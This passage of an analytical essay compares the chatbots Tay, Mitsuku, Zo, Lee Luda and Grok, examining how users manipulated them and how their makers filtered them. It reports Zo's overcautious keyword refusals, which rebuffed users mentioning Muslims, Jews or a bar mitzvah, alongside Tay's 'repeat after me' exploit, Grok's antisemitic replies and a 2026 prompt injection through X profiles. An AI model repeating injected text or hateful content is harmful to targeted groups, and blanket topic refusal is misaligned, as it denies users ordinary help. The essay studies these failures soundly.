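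They also claim more than their evidence supports when they write that the "same code" worked well in China and became "a racist sociopath" among American users. Nobody has shown publicly that Tay and XiaoIce shared code, and XiaoIce also had embarrassing incidents on Weibo.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, call Tay "learning software", meaning software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that developers can't know in advance how such a program will behave, so developers should expect it to do something they haven't anticipated. In their view, Microsoft's failure to foresee this particular attack is therefore no excuse. They call it reckless to have released Tay to the public when the company knew, or ought to have known, that it could not predict Tay's behaviour. They had argued in 2008 that designers, trainers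 and anyone who puts such a program into use all share responsibility for avoiding harm, and that ignorance of what it will do is itself an ethical lapse.

They assume that Tay's learning caused the trouble, which is uncertain. But if they are wrong, the case against Microsoft is stronger, because anyone could predict, without a theory of learning software, that a bot which repeats anything on command on a public website will repeat something vile, and a tester could have discovered this in a minute.

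Microsoft also had plenty of warning that people would try to misuse Tay. Neff and Nagy cite research from 2001 in which users tended to dominate chatbots, be rude to them and treat them as stupid. In the month Tay launched, Microsoft's own team in Japan published counts of how often users told Rinna to die. Twitter was already notorious for harassment. Caroline Sinders, a designer whom Neff and Nagy quote, wrote that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". Quinn thought designers should always ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

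The technology analyst Azeem Azhar listed several simple precautions Microsoft could have taken in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*: a blocklist, a narrower range of replies, or people checking Tay's output for the first few days. Hammond wanted a program that could recognise when users were playing with it, which is harder to build. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, wrote that Microsoft should have known better because the established state of the art was better.

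Microsoft's best defence is that all this is easier to see afterwards. Its researchers had done user studies, and they had the example of XiaoIce, which had talked to millions of people and was still online. But this shows only that they weren't indifferent to the risks. They expected hostile users and had prepared for "many types of abuses", in Lee's words, but they underestimated those users.

Bryson argues that a program can act in the world without being a moral agent, and she credits Microsoft with taking ownership of its mistake. She is replying to Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots who, she reports, told a conference that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency. Her view seems right for Tay. The people who typed the slurs were responsible for typing them, and the ones who set out to hurt Quinn did something worse than anyone at Microsoft did. But Microsoft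 was also responsible, because it chose the platform, wrote the function that copied users' words and published the results from its own account.

Miller and colleagues make four demands based on the case. Developers should control the environment in which a program first learns. Governments should regulate such experiments, perhaps through bodies like the review boards that approve university research on people. Companies should be open about what they don't know about their systems, and they should test and filter learning software more than ordinary software. The demand for review boards is very broad, because the paper's definition of learning software, taken literally, covers a phone keyboard that adapts to its owner's vocabulary. Few people would want a board to review phone keyboards. Miller and colleagues also prefer programs to be "boringly predictable", a standard that would rule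 out most social chatbots, including XiaoIce.

Miller and colleagues are more practical about human monitoring, which they regard as a minimum for the first 24 hours. They write that it would have kept all the offensive output from the public. That is true only if people had approved each tweet before it appeared, since staff who just watched the account would have seen a racist tweet when everyone else did. At 100 tweets a minute and six seconds to read each one, Microsoft would have needed ten people working at any time, and more at busy hours. It could have afforded that for a day or two, or made Tay slower. Miller and colleagues add that the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded, and would probably have concluded that Tay was immune.

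### Why 4chan failed with Mitsuku

Mitsuku, an award-winning English-language chatbot from Pandorabots, faced some of the same opponents as Tay. Lauren Kunze, the company's chief executive, said that trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt it and had failed each time. She explained to Quartz that the bot could remember details within a conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything new before the bot could use it with everyone (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018).

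If a user tells Mitsuku that his name is Sam and that the Holocaust never happened, it can call him Sam for the rest of the conversation. But the claim about the Holocaust won't change what Mitsuku tells other users unless the supervisor accepts it, however many people repeat it.

This counts against the view that American users, or English-speaking internet users in general, would have ruined any chatbot. Members of the same message board attacked both bots but succeeded only with Tay. However, Kunze was describing her own product when Microsoft's failures were good publicity for it, and she gave no figures for the size of the attacks. The trolls may also have put much more effort into Tay, which had Microsoft's name on it and posted its replies publicly.

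Mitsuku's rule would have prevented only part of what happened to Tay. It would have kept one user's slurs out of Tay's replies to others, if that happened at all, but it would not have stopped "repeat after me", which works without the bot retaining anything, or a cheerful comment on a photograph of Hitler. To prevent those, Microsoft needed to check Tay's posts before they went out. Checking what a bot learns is much easier, because a supervisor can leave a new fact in the queue for a week without keeping anyone waiting for a reply.

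## Zo in the United States

Less than nine months after shutting down Tay, Microsoft released another chatbot, Zo, to the American public. Zo also presented as a young woman, joked in internet slang and was aimed at a similar audience, so it is the nearest thing to a second trial in the same country. However, it had a different design and started on a single messaging app, without a public Twitter feed like Tay's.

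The trial is hard to interpret because Microsoft changed many things at once and nobody outside the company knows how much of Tay it kept. Zo shared a framework with XiaoIce and Rinna. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft's Chatbot Zo Calls The Quran Violent* reported that Zo also had the same "technological backbone" as Tay, though Microsoft described Zo's version as more advanced.

### Launch, platforms and closure

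News of Zo came out on 5 December 2016, when the website MSPoweruser reported that Microsoft was testing it on the messaging app Kik. Microsoft (2016) announced Zo on 13 December.

Accounts differ on who could use Zo. Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016) says Zo was available on Kik by invitation only. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft's Zo chatbot launches on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat* says anyone on Kik could already talk to it, and people needed invitations to use it on Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat. Windows Central's *Microsoft has a new AI bot in town* also says the invitations were for people who were not on Kik, so Wired UK probably misread the sign-up form.

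Microsoft was more cautious with Zo than it had been with Tay, which started on Twitter, Snapchat, GroupMe and Kik, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo*. Entrepreneur linked the choice of Kik for Zo to Tay's public failure on Twitter. That is a reasonable guess, but Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed it.

Zo later spread to other services, and Microsoft withdrew it from them in stages in 2019:

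| Service | Who could see what Zo wrote | End in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Kik and Skype | The user | 7 March |
| Twitter | Anyone, for Zo's posts; probably only the user, for chats | Posts 1 March, chats 7 March |
| Instagram | Anyone | 1 March |
| Facebook | Anyone, for Zo's posts; the user, for chats on Messenger | Posts 1 March, chats 19 July |
| Samsung phones on the AT&T network | The user | 19 July |
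| GroupMe | The user, or everyone in a group that had added Zo | 7 September |

The entry for Twitter chats is an inference from the dates. Microsoft stopped Zo's posts on Twitter six days before it stopped Zo's chats there, so the two were evidently separate, and the chats were probably private messages. If so, strangers saw very few of Zo's replies on any service, whereas they could read Tay's replies on Twitter as they appeared.

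GroupMe was the main exception to one-to-one chat. In February 2019 students at Indiana University were warning one another that Zo spread viruses and stole information. Microsoft told the Indiana Daily Student that Zo could read only conversations to which someone had invited it (*GroupMe bot Zo does not give phones viruses or steal information*, 2019). Users could also message Zo to ask what it knew about them or to clear its memory of them. But one member's invitation exposed the whole group's messages to the bot, so students had some reason to worry about privacy, though the rumour about viruses was unfounded.

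### Long conversations

Many Americans enjoyed talking to Zo. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) describes a user who asked Zo whether it had any family. Zo replied that it had the sitcom *Modern Family* on its video recorder and asked whether that counted.

Microsoft reported that by the time it officially announced Zo, the chatbot had talked to more than 100,000 people in the United States. More than 5,000 of them, or about one in 20, had chatted with it for over an hour. Zo's longest continuous conversation, with an American user, lasted 1,229 turns over 9 hours and 53 minutes, or one turn every 29 seconds. This was the record for any Microsoft chatbot, including XiaoIce, which had been running for two and a half years and had over 40 million users.

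One person's very long conversation is little evidence of how a typical user behaved, and the figures don't cover what people talked about. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans only wanted to break chatbots. They also show that a bot could refuse to discuss politics and keep some people talking for hours.

### How Zo avoided a subject

Zo refused to discuss politics from the start. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft's new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn't always make sense* (2016) reported that even a casual mention of Donald Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan prompted a refusal. Zo was more willing to discuss the origin of the pickle, according to BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

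Microsoft never published Zo's code, but the chatbot's replies suggest a simple procedure. The system first checked the user's message against a blocklist. If it found a match, it sent an editorial response, whatever else the message contained. If the user kept returning to the subject, Zo eventually left the conversation, once with the words "like im better than u bye". The system looked for a fitting reply only when it found no match.

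The best evidence that Zo's refusals were prewritten is that it repeated one word for word. When MSPoweruser asked about Trump in December 2016, Zo answered, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss." About seven months later, a BuzzFeed News reporter sent it the politician Sarah Palin's name and got the same reply, as quoted in Neowin's *Shades of Tay*. A program composing each reply afresh would be unlikely to repeat 13 words exactly. VentureBeat likewise described Zo as "hardcoded" to avoid Tay's worst tendencies.

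XiaoIce dodged Chinese politics in a similar way, but Zo's list seems to have been Microsoft's own choice, since no American censor required it.

### Bullied, and bullied for being Muslim

The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin talked to Zo on and off for more than a year, on Messenger and Kik. She published the results in 2018 in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. Her most telling examples are pairs of similar messages:

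| Message to Zo | Zo's reply |
|---|---|
| "I get bullied sometimes" | "ugh, i hate that that's happening to you. what happened?" |
| "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" | "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion" |
| "We have church on Sunday" | "sure, but I have to go to work after" |
| The song Zo had just sent "played at my bar mitzvah" | A condescending refusal |

Zo's other replies to the message about being Muslim included "For the last time, pls stop talking politics". It reacted the same way to mentions of Jews, Arabs, the Middle East and well-known American politicians. For much of the year it also reacted badly to the names Iraq and Iran, even in a greeting.

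The first pair is strong evidence that the word "Muslim" caused the refusal, since the messages were otherwise almost identical. A third message, such as "I get bullied sometimes for being Christian", would have strengthened it by showing whether Zo treated all religions this way. The church and bar mitzvah messages partly show this, but they differ in more than the religion. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because Stuart-Ulin reports getting the same refusal every time she used a flagged word.

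Stuart-Ulin noticed that nearly all the forbidden subjects matched the ones trolls had used against Tay. This may explain why church was acceptable. Jokes about church had played little part in Tay's scandal, so if Microsoft built the list from that scandal, it could have left church off without intending to favour Christians. The effect on Jewish and Muslim users was the same whatever the reason. She also pointed out that teenagers are far more likely than trolls to mention a bar mitzvah.

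Microsoft's *Video Abstract* described Zo as having the personality of a 22-year-old, but BuzzFeed News said it was designed for teenagers, and Stuart-Ulin thought the girl in its picture looked about 14. A teenager might well tell such a bot about being bullied, but it is unknown how many did so and met a refusal.

Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances" to protect Zo from exploitation, but declined to say why "bar mitzvah" drew a negative response. Soon after Quartz asked for comment, Zo began responding more mildly to some words. When a user mentioned Jews or Arabs, it tried to change the subject before eventually leaving the conversation. The message about being bullied for being Muslim still failed. If Microsoft made this change because of Quartz's questions, its staff could soften Zo's response to a word within weeks, so the earlier rudeness was avoidable with the existing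 technology.

### What the blocklist missed

A year before the Quartz article, BuzzFeed News had reported the opposite problem in Zo. After Zo deflected the message about Palin, the reporter asked, "What do you think about healthcare?" In its fourth message of the conversation, Zo answered, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent." When the reporter sent only Osama bin Laden's name, Zo said that years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration had led to his capture.

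The two replies got past the filter for different reasons. Bin Laden's name was missing from the list but could easily have been included. The healthcare question contained nothing that anyone would think to block, so to stop that reply, the program had to check what Zo was about to send as well as what the user had typed. Even then, a search for "Quran" would have missed "quaran". The misspelling also suggests that a person originally wrote the sentence, perhaps in an online argument about Islam, and that Zo retrieved it or learned to imitate it. Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Zo's personality came from publicly available conversations and some private chats.

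Microsoft said that it had acted to eliminate this kind of behaviour and that such replies were rare. If they had made up one reply in a thousand, the chance of getting one within four messages would have been about 0.4%. They were probably much more common when users brought up politics, though the reporter may have been very lucky or may have had other conversations first. Microsoft also said it objected to the controversial answers because they would not encourage people to keep chatting. That is an odd reason to object to a remark that insults a religion, but it is consistent with how Microsoft judged its bots, which was by the length of their conversations.

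Zo also embarrassed Microsoft in July 2017 by calling Windows 10 "spyware" after being asked whether it was good. Vanian reported in 2018 that the company had to adjust Zo repeatedly after this incident and the one about the Quran.

None of this became a scandal on Tay's scale. Microsoft said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so Zo's safeguards never faced the kind of attack that Tay's did. Zo's conversations were private, which may have discouraged such attempts by denying trolls an audience. Privacy also left a smaller public record of Zo's failures. Outsiders could read Tay's tweets, but they know of Zo's remark about the Quran only because a reporter published it.

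### Whether refusal was the lesser harm

*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) argues that blocklists are the wrong way to keep a chatbot from being racist. Kenton O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research, so the criticism came partly from inside the company.

A public blocklist filter for Twitter bots, written by the programmer Darius Kazemi, rejects any post that contains a listed string of letters, even inside a longer word. One ethnic slur forms the first four letters of "Pakistan", so the filter blocks that word too. Kazemi said he was willing to lose a few words like it to keep slurs out. Schlesinger and colleagues object that Pakistan is a country, and that a bot that cannot mention it makes the country and its diaspora invisible.

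Their deeper objection is that racism does not lie in particular words. They quote the writer Gloria Naylor, who described how Black people in her grandmother's living room took a word that white people used to degrade them and gave it a meaning of their own. A list of words cannot distinguish the two uses. Leaving race out doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. Amazon said race played no part in the software that planned its one-day deliveries, but in major American cities the service went almost exclusively to white neighbourhoods.

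Schlesinger and colleagues also tried Zo in September 2017. They told it how much they loved A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that blends hip-hop with the music of indigenous peoples. Zo did not recognize the group, so they asked it to look them up. When they later asked what it thought, with a typing error in the question, it answered "Choctaw", a Native American people from the south-east of the continent. They suggest that the program had linked the group's name with indigenous people in general and replied with the name of one such people. That is a guess, but a blocklist would not help with such a reply, because "Choctaw" is not an offensive word and blocking it would only shut out Choctaw users.

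Schlesinger and colleagues propose three alternatives. Developers could collect conversations in which people talk about race in many different ways, pay fairly for the work, and train bots on them. A bot that could not handle a topic could bring in other bots with more specialised knowledge. Researchers could also develop neural networks that people can adjust after discovering a harmful association. This last proposal needed basic research, unlike the first, which mainly needed money. They did not test any of the proposals, and they offer little advice for a company whose bot is already talking to the public.

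Such a company has serious reasons to make its chatbot refuse some topics. *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, Microsoft's training text for developers, recommends cautious filters that developers can then adapt as they learn from users. It also advises avoiding controversial topics as far as possible. *Ethical bot-making*, a guide for people who build bots, concedes that word filters are crude and miss a lot, but argues that people forgive a bot that unwittingly implies something unpleasant more readily than one that repeats a slur.

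Zo's remark that the Quran was very violent is probably the best argument for this view. A girl who told Zo she was bullied for being Muslim would have been hurt to read that it had no interest in religion, but that remark would have hurt her more.

The strength of this argument depends on how many harmless messages the filter blocks for each dangerous one. Suppose 1,000 messages contain the word "Muslim" and 20 of them would lead Zo to say something vile. Refusing them all prevents 20 vile replies but rebuffs 980 people, most of them probably Muslims or their friends. Those users had no say in this tradeoff, but Microsoft had reason to accept it, since a single screenshot could damage the company while a user who felt snubbed would usually just leave.

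Zo also refused in a more harmful way than it had to. It could have avoided a debate about Islam without telling a bullied user to stop talking politics, by saying it was sorry and no good at discussing religion, then asking what had happened. It already sent most of that reply to users who mentioned being bullied without using the word "Muslim".

Another option was to react to hostility instead of the subject. Andy Mauro, co-founder of the chatbot company Automat, told Quartz that his firm's "troll models" separated angry but genuine customers from people who swore at a bot for no reason. The bots answered off-colour messages with a stern, flat-mouthed emoji. Mauro said this worked really well, though he gave no figures. This approach might have spared the user with the bar mitzvah, but would not have prevented the remark about the Quran, because that followed a polite question.

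### What Microsoft changed after Tay

Microsoft made other changes besides the blocklist. Eric Horvitz, the research manager who had criticised Tay's preparation, told Vanian that Microsoft now released its bots slowly and watched how they behaved as their audience grew. Staff constantly monitored the conversations. Microsoft told Quartz that Zo still learned from its conversations with people, and that the team used rules and "real-time human injection" alongside machine learning. Zo's better record is evidence that a bot could learn from Americans in some form without repeating Tay's collapse, but it doesn't show which safeguard was responsible.

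In November 2018 Microsoft published ten guidelines for conversational bots. Lili Cheng, the vice president who announced them, credited lessons from Zo and the voice assistant Cortana but did not mention Tay (Microsoft, 2018). The guidelines advise developers to consider how people will use a bot and to prevent abuse from the start. They also advise developers to tell users that they may be talking to a machine, to be open about its limits, and to consider involving people when a bot deals with jobs, money, health or mental well-being. Microsoft offered software to detect offensive text and trace the causes of errors.

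Much of this is sensible, but it suits bots with a narrow job better than social chatbots. Cheng's example was a bot that takes pizza orders, which should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. A pizza bot loses nothing by avoiding these topics, but Zo was supposed to talk about its users' lives, which for many people include a religion or an experience of racism. Microsoft acknowledges the difference in its training text, where it calls more open conversations "high-risk" and says they need a large investment in content and substantial monitoring.

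In 2019, Microsoft's *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* illustrated the guidelines with an easier case than Zo, an assistant that emailed potential customers to find out whether they wanted to buy something. If it could not work out what a customer meant, it flagged the conversation for an employee, who could take over. That works when a customer can wait for an email, but a teenager who had just told Zo about being bullied expected an answer in seconds. By Microsoft's count, the team was also dealing with more than 100 million conversations.

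## Lee Luda in South Korea and Grok on X: two later cases that test the explanations

Why XiaoIce and Rinna lasted and Tay didn't can't be explained from Microsoft's four bots alone, because the bots in different countries also differed in other ways. Tay was ruder than XiaoIce and had different users, and Zo differed from Tay in design and platform. All four also came from one company, whose habits may have shaped every result.

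Two chatbots from other companies help separate some of these factors. Lee Luda, from the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab, had several features that people have credited for XiaoIce's and Rinna's success: East Asian users, one-to-one chat and the persona of a friendly young woman. But Scatter Lab withdrew it after 20 days. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public on X, formerly Twitter, where Tay also posted. In July 2025, nine years after Tay, Grok praised Hitler there, despite using much more advanced technology. Grok is less purely a social chatbot than the others, since many people use it to check facts, but xAI also wants it to be funny and engaging.

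### Twenty days of Lee Luda

Scatter Lab launched Luda (Iruda in some English-language reports) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 as a 20-year-old university student. In an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (채, 2021), the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, said that 820,000 people had talked to the bot before it closed on 12 January.

Some of them harassed it sexually and posted the conversations. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, studied 639 conversations that users had published and found that users devised creative ways to game the bot without being penalised. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, later reused 609 of these conversations, all screenshots from a Korean forum devoted to Luda. Human annotators had labelled 84 of them as sexual harassment or perversion and 59 as hate speech or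 controversial social issues, together about a quarter of the total. Another 171 were friendly chats and 80 were romantic.

The annotators also labelled what each user seemed to be trying to do. In 300 conversations, the user wasn't testing Luda at all. The rest included 109 technical tests, 70 attempts to get its opinion on social issues, and 59 attempts to "tame" it by training it to play a sexual or romantic part. Users chose which chats to post, so these figures don't measure how common abuse was among Luda's 820,000 users. Although Luda replied in private, people who abused it still had an audience because they posted their chats.

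Luda's own replies caused a second scandal. Buaeri reported in *"Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* that the bot had given discriminatory answers about lesbians and Black people. Kim said that his team had tried to prevent this by picking out biased and violent words from users' conversations in a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people, and banning Luda from using them. He admitted that this was insufficient.

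A pilot of that size could easily fail to reveal a trick that many later users would discover. Suppose one person in 5,000 would think of a particular way to draw out a slur. The pilot would have had about a one in three chance of including such a person, whereas Luda's 820,000 users would have included about 164. A list of banned words, like Zo's blocklist, also fails to account for context. Kim gave the example of "I don't like that person", which contains no word to ban but can be discriminatory as an answer to certain questions.

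### Other people's messages as a store of replies

Luda used retrieval, choosing its replies from a store of messages taken from private conversations. Scatter Lab ran two other apps, Text At and Science of Love, which collected users' messages from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. Science of Love estimated how fond two people were of each other. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the company used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to train Luda's algorithms. It then filled the store with 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

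This casts doubt on the idea that a young female persona keeps a bot from saying offensive things. XiaoIce's developers had justified such a persona with their analysis of who swore and bullied, but Luda drew its replies from messages written by young women, and some were still hateful. People may write things to a close friend that they would never post in public. Other messages may have been harmless until Luda sent them in answer to a question about lesbians.

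Luda therefore probably did not have to learn prejudice from its users, who could get a hateful sentence out of the store by asking the right question. No public evidence shows that Scatter Lab added users' messages to the store during those 20 days.

Users of Science of Love, who had written the stored messages, also complained, surprised to learn that Scatter Lab had used their chats. In *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*, Choi reported a growing online movement to suspend Luda after the practice became public. Three days after the suspension, the company said it would destroy the database and the trained model once the official investigations ended, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

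In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission penalised Scatter Lab for eight violations of the country's privacy law. People who logged in to the two apps had accepted terms that mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission ruled that accepting this was not explicit consent, because users could not have guessed from it that their messages would help build a chatbot. It also found that the company had not tried to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses in the training data. Scatter Lab had also published 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, revealing 22 first names and 34 locations.

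The penalty was 103.3 million won (then about $92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won administrative fine, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). That is a small sum, about 172 won for each of the 600,000 people whose messages were involved. Users also brought a class action. A Seoul court ruled on it in June 2025, and the case went to appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

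Kim disputed part of this account. He told 채 that the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database so that Luda could not leak anyone's phone number or password. He presumably meant Latin letters, since removing Korean ones too would have left no messages. Removing Latin letters and numbers would have deleted phone numbers but left friends' names in Korean script. He also said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or "mosaics". He made this claim while discussing personal data, and he didn't deny Luda's offensive comments when the interviewers turned to them.

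By August 2021 Scatter Lab was rebuilding Luda. It had asked users of Science of Love for consent again. It also planned to have three people check whether each item of data was discriminatory, consult ethics experts and run public beta tests. The largest change was that the new Luda would no longer send stored sentences. If the database contained "I'm still doing this", the bot might write "I'm working hard" instead.

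This should make it harder for one person's private message to reach a stranger word for word. But staff would no longer have a fixed store of replies to check and clean, and a bot that writes its own sentences can produce insults that were never in the store. The changes were still plans when Kim described them, so they are evidence of what Scatter Lab thought had gone wrong, but not of whether they worked.

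### Culture and private chat after Luda

If East Asian politeness protected chatbots, it should have protected Luda. Politeness could still explain the outcomes in China and Japan, but the explanation would have to rest on a specific difference between those countries and South Korea rather than a general contrast between Asians and Americans.

Rinna is a further problem for the cultural account. Its users were often abusive too, yet Microsoft ran it for years, whereas Luda lasted less than three weeks. User abuse alone therefore can't explain why Luda was withdrawn so much sooner. Luda's hateful replies and the use of private messages are more likely explanations.

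Private chat did not prevent a scandal for Luda either, because users could post screenshots of their conversations on public forums. Privacy may have slowed the scandal, given that Tay lasted 16 hours and Luda 20 days. But Luda talked to hundreds of thousands of people in that time, and a homophobic reply would have hurt a lesbian user even if nobody else saw it.

Without the privacy scandal, Scatter Lab might have kept Luda online while it lengthened the list of banned words, as Microsoft did with Zo. The case is strong evidence that Asian users and private chat don't prevent abuse or hateful replies, but weaker evidence that hateful replies alone would have ended the service. It strengthens the explanation that design, particularly the choice of source material, affected how the chatbots fared. It offers little evidence about platform moderation, because there is no sign that Facebook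 stepped in. Chinese platforms may have given XiaoIce protection that Luda lacked, but the evidence fits equally well with XiaoIce having had a better filter of its own.

### Sixteen hours of Grok

Grok first appeared in November 2023. Anyone on X can get a reply from Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and the reply is usually a short public post. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, writes that Musk wanted an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly.

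On Tuesday 8 July, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded with antisemitic remarks about the surname. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Grok also linked the account to a woman in a screenshot who appears to have had nothing to do with it. Her video had been online since at least 2021.

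Andrew Torba, founder of Gab, a social network known for extremist content, noticed Grok's output and posted that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user asked Grok which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Elsewhere, neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to describe violent rapes. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character.

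xAI later published an unusually detailed explanation, which the Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces. A large language model such as Grok receives a set of written instructions, called a system prompt, along with each user's message. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepared this material for the bot on X. The update accidentally restored some old instructions. Staff saw bad replies the next morning, and at 3:13 p.m. the company disabled the bot. The faulty version had been active for about 16 hours, almost exactly as long as Tay.

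To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system and check whether the fault disappears. It blamed three instructions:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should answer "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

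According to xAI, the instructions led Grok to prioritize agreeing with earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly. Grok could therefore reinforce hate speech that a user had already introduced. Musk similarly wrote on X that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

NPR had reported that the outburst seemed to stem from a different instruction. Over the holiday weekend, xAI had openly told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. It removed that line the following Tuesday. xAI had a reason to prefer its own explanation, since accidentally restoring old code is less embarrassing than carrying out its owner's wishes. It did not publish the results of its experiments.

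The timing partly supports xAI's version. The public instruction had been in place since the weekend, but the worst posts came within hours of the update on Monday night. The two sets of instructions may have combined to produce the posts, because both encouraged Grok to offend. Either way, xAI had changed Grok's instructions shortly before Grok praised Hitler.

### From a hostile post to a public reply

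NPR compared Grok with Tay at the time, and Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, called such failures a chronic problem for chatbots based on machine learning. The path from users' words to the bot's public account was similar in both cases, but the software worked differently at several points:

| Step | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Users found weaknesses that were present at launch | xAI changed the instructions of a bot already in use |
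| Entry of hostile material | Users dictated sentences, asked leading questions and sent pictures | Grok received the user's post and earlier posts in the thread |
| Making the reply | Tay copied some text; how it produced the rest is not public | A large language model composed new text and followed the thread's tone |
| Publication | On Tay's Twitter account | On Grok's X account |
| End | Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours | xAI disabled replies on X after about 16 hours |

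The technology differs most at the third step. "Repeat after me" made Tay copy a sentence, so the attacker had to supply the slur, whereas Grok could produce one itself. If a thread contains three posts blaming Jews for something and the instructions call for a matching tone, an antisemitic reply becomes more likely. The same question under three posts about football would get a different answer. A user therefore didn't have to type anything that a blocklist would catch.

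Grok did not have to learn anything permanently for this to happen, since users' words affected what it wrote next in the thread but did not alter the model. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, so fixing the problem did not require retraining. This makes it seem even less necessary to explain Tay's behavior with the usual story that users taught it to be racist.

Grok's public replies did get back to it in another way, through web search. A few days later, xAI reported that when someone asked its newer model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and found the viral joke that it was called MechaHitler (quoted in Willison, 2025). A bot that can search the web can therefore draw on its own earlier replies, though nobody has shown that Tay had this problem.

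The trigger matters most for the explanations because it was a change to the bot. Grok had been answering people on X for some time, and on the evening of 7 July its users did not suddenly become antisemitic, nor did the platform abandon its rules. Tay failed on its first day in public, so it offers no earlier period for comparison. The Grok case is better evidence for the explanation from design than any comparison between China and America, where many things differ at once.

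The comparison is imperfect because Grok had caused problems before. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes, and it expressed doubt about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI blamed the South African replies on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. In February, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. But these episodes also suggest that the problem lay in Grok's instructions and in how easily people at xAI could change them.

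The audience still mattered, because Grok needed hostile posts to match, and people rushed to provoke it once they saw what it would say. xAI cited "increased abusive usage" in explaining the shutdown. But the case weakens the idea that rude Americans are a sufficient cause, since plenty of people had been rude to Grok before July. Users also reported tirades in other languages. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

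Looser moderation on the platform probably made things worse. After Musk bought Twitter, he reinstated the accounts of avowed white supremacists and cut much of the safety staff, and antisemitic speech surged in the following months. This gave Grok more hateful threads to imitate. However, those cuts came well before July 2025, so they can't explain why the outburst began that week. xAI said that its other Grok services were unaffected, but the faulty instructions applied only to the bot on X, so this difference doesn't show whether the instructions or the platform was to blame.

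### Grok up to late 2026

xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts and threads that had set Grok off, and added monitoring and new checks before release. It kept the basic arrangement, in which strangers' posts go into the bot and its replies come out in public. In August 2025 X briefly suspended Grok's own account, as the Indian fact-checking site BOOM reported, so the platform's moderation could stop even its owner's bot. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error".

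In Grok's next large scandal, in late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to alter photographs of real people, including children, and it produced images of them undressed. Grok was carrying out simple requests, and no one had to trick it into offering an opinion. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were generated and spread on X.

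The public setting helped the practice spread. According to Masnick and Bode's blog Techdirt, Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and later warned that people who misused the tool would "suffer consequences". xAI had restricted image generation by 9 January (AP News, 2026). Five months later, an investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit fakes, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

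In August 2026 users found a method similar to Tay's "repeat after me". They wrote provocative claims in their X profiles, and Grok repeated them in public, including a false accusation that Musk had committed a serious crime and a call to kill him, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). Grok's own explanation was prompt injection, meaning that the program treated text as an instruction when it should have treated it as information. A chatbot's account of its own errors is weak evidence, but this one fits what the users did. The incident counts against the view that Tay failed only because the technology of 2016 was primitive.

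Grok was still replying publicly in November 2026, when *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reported that it had criticised Musk. Its owner could change its instructions at will but evidently could not control everything it wrote.

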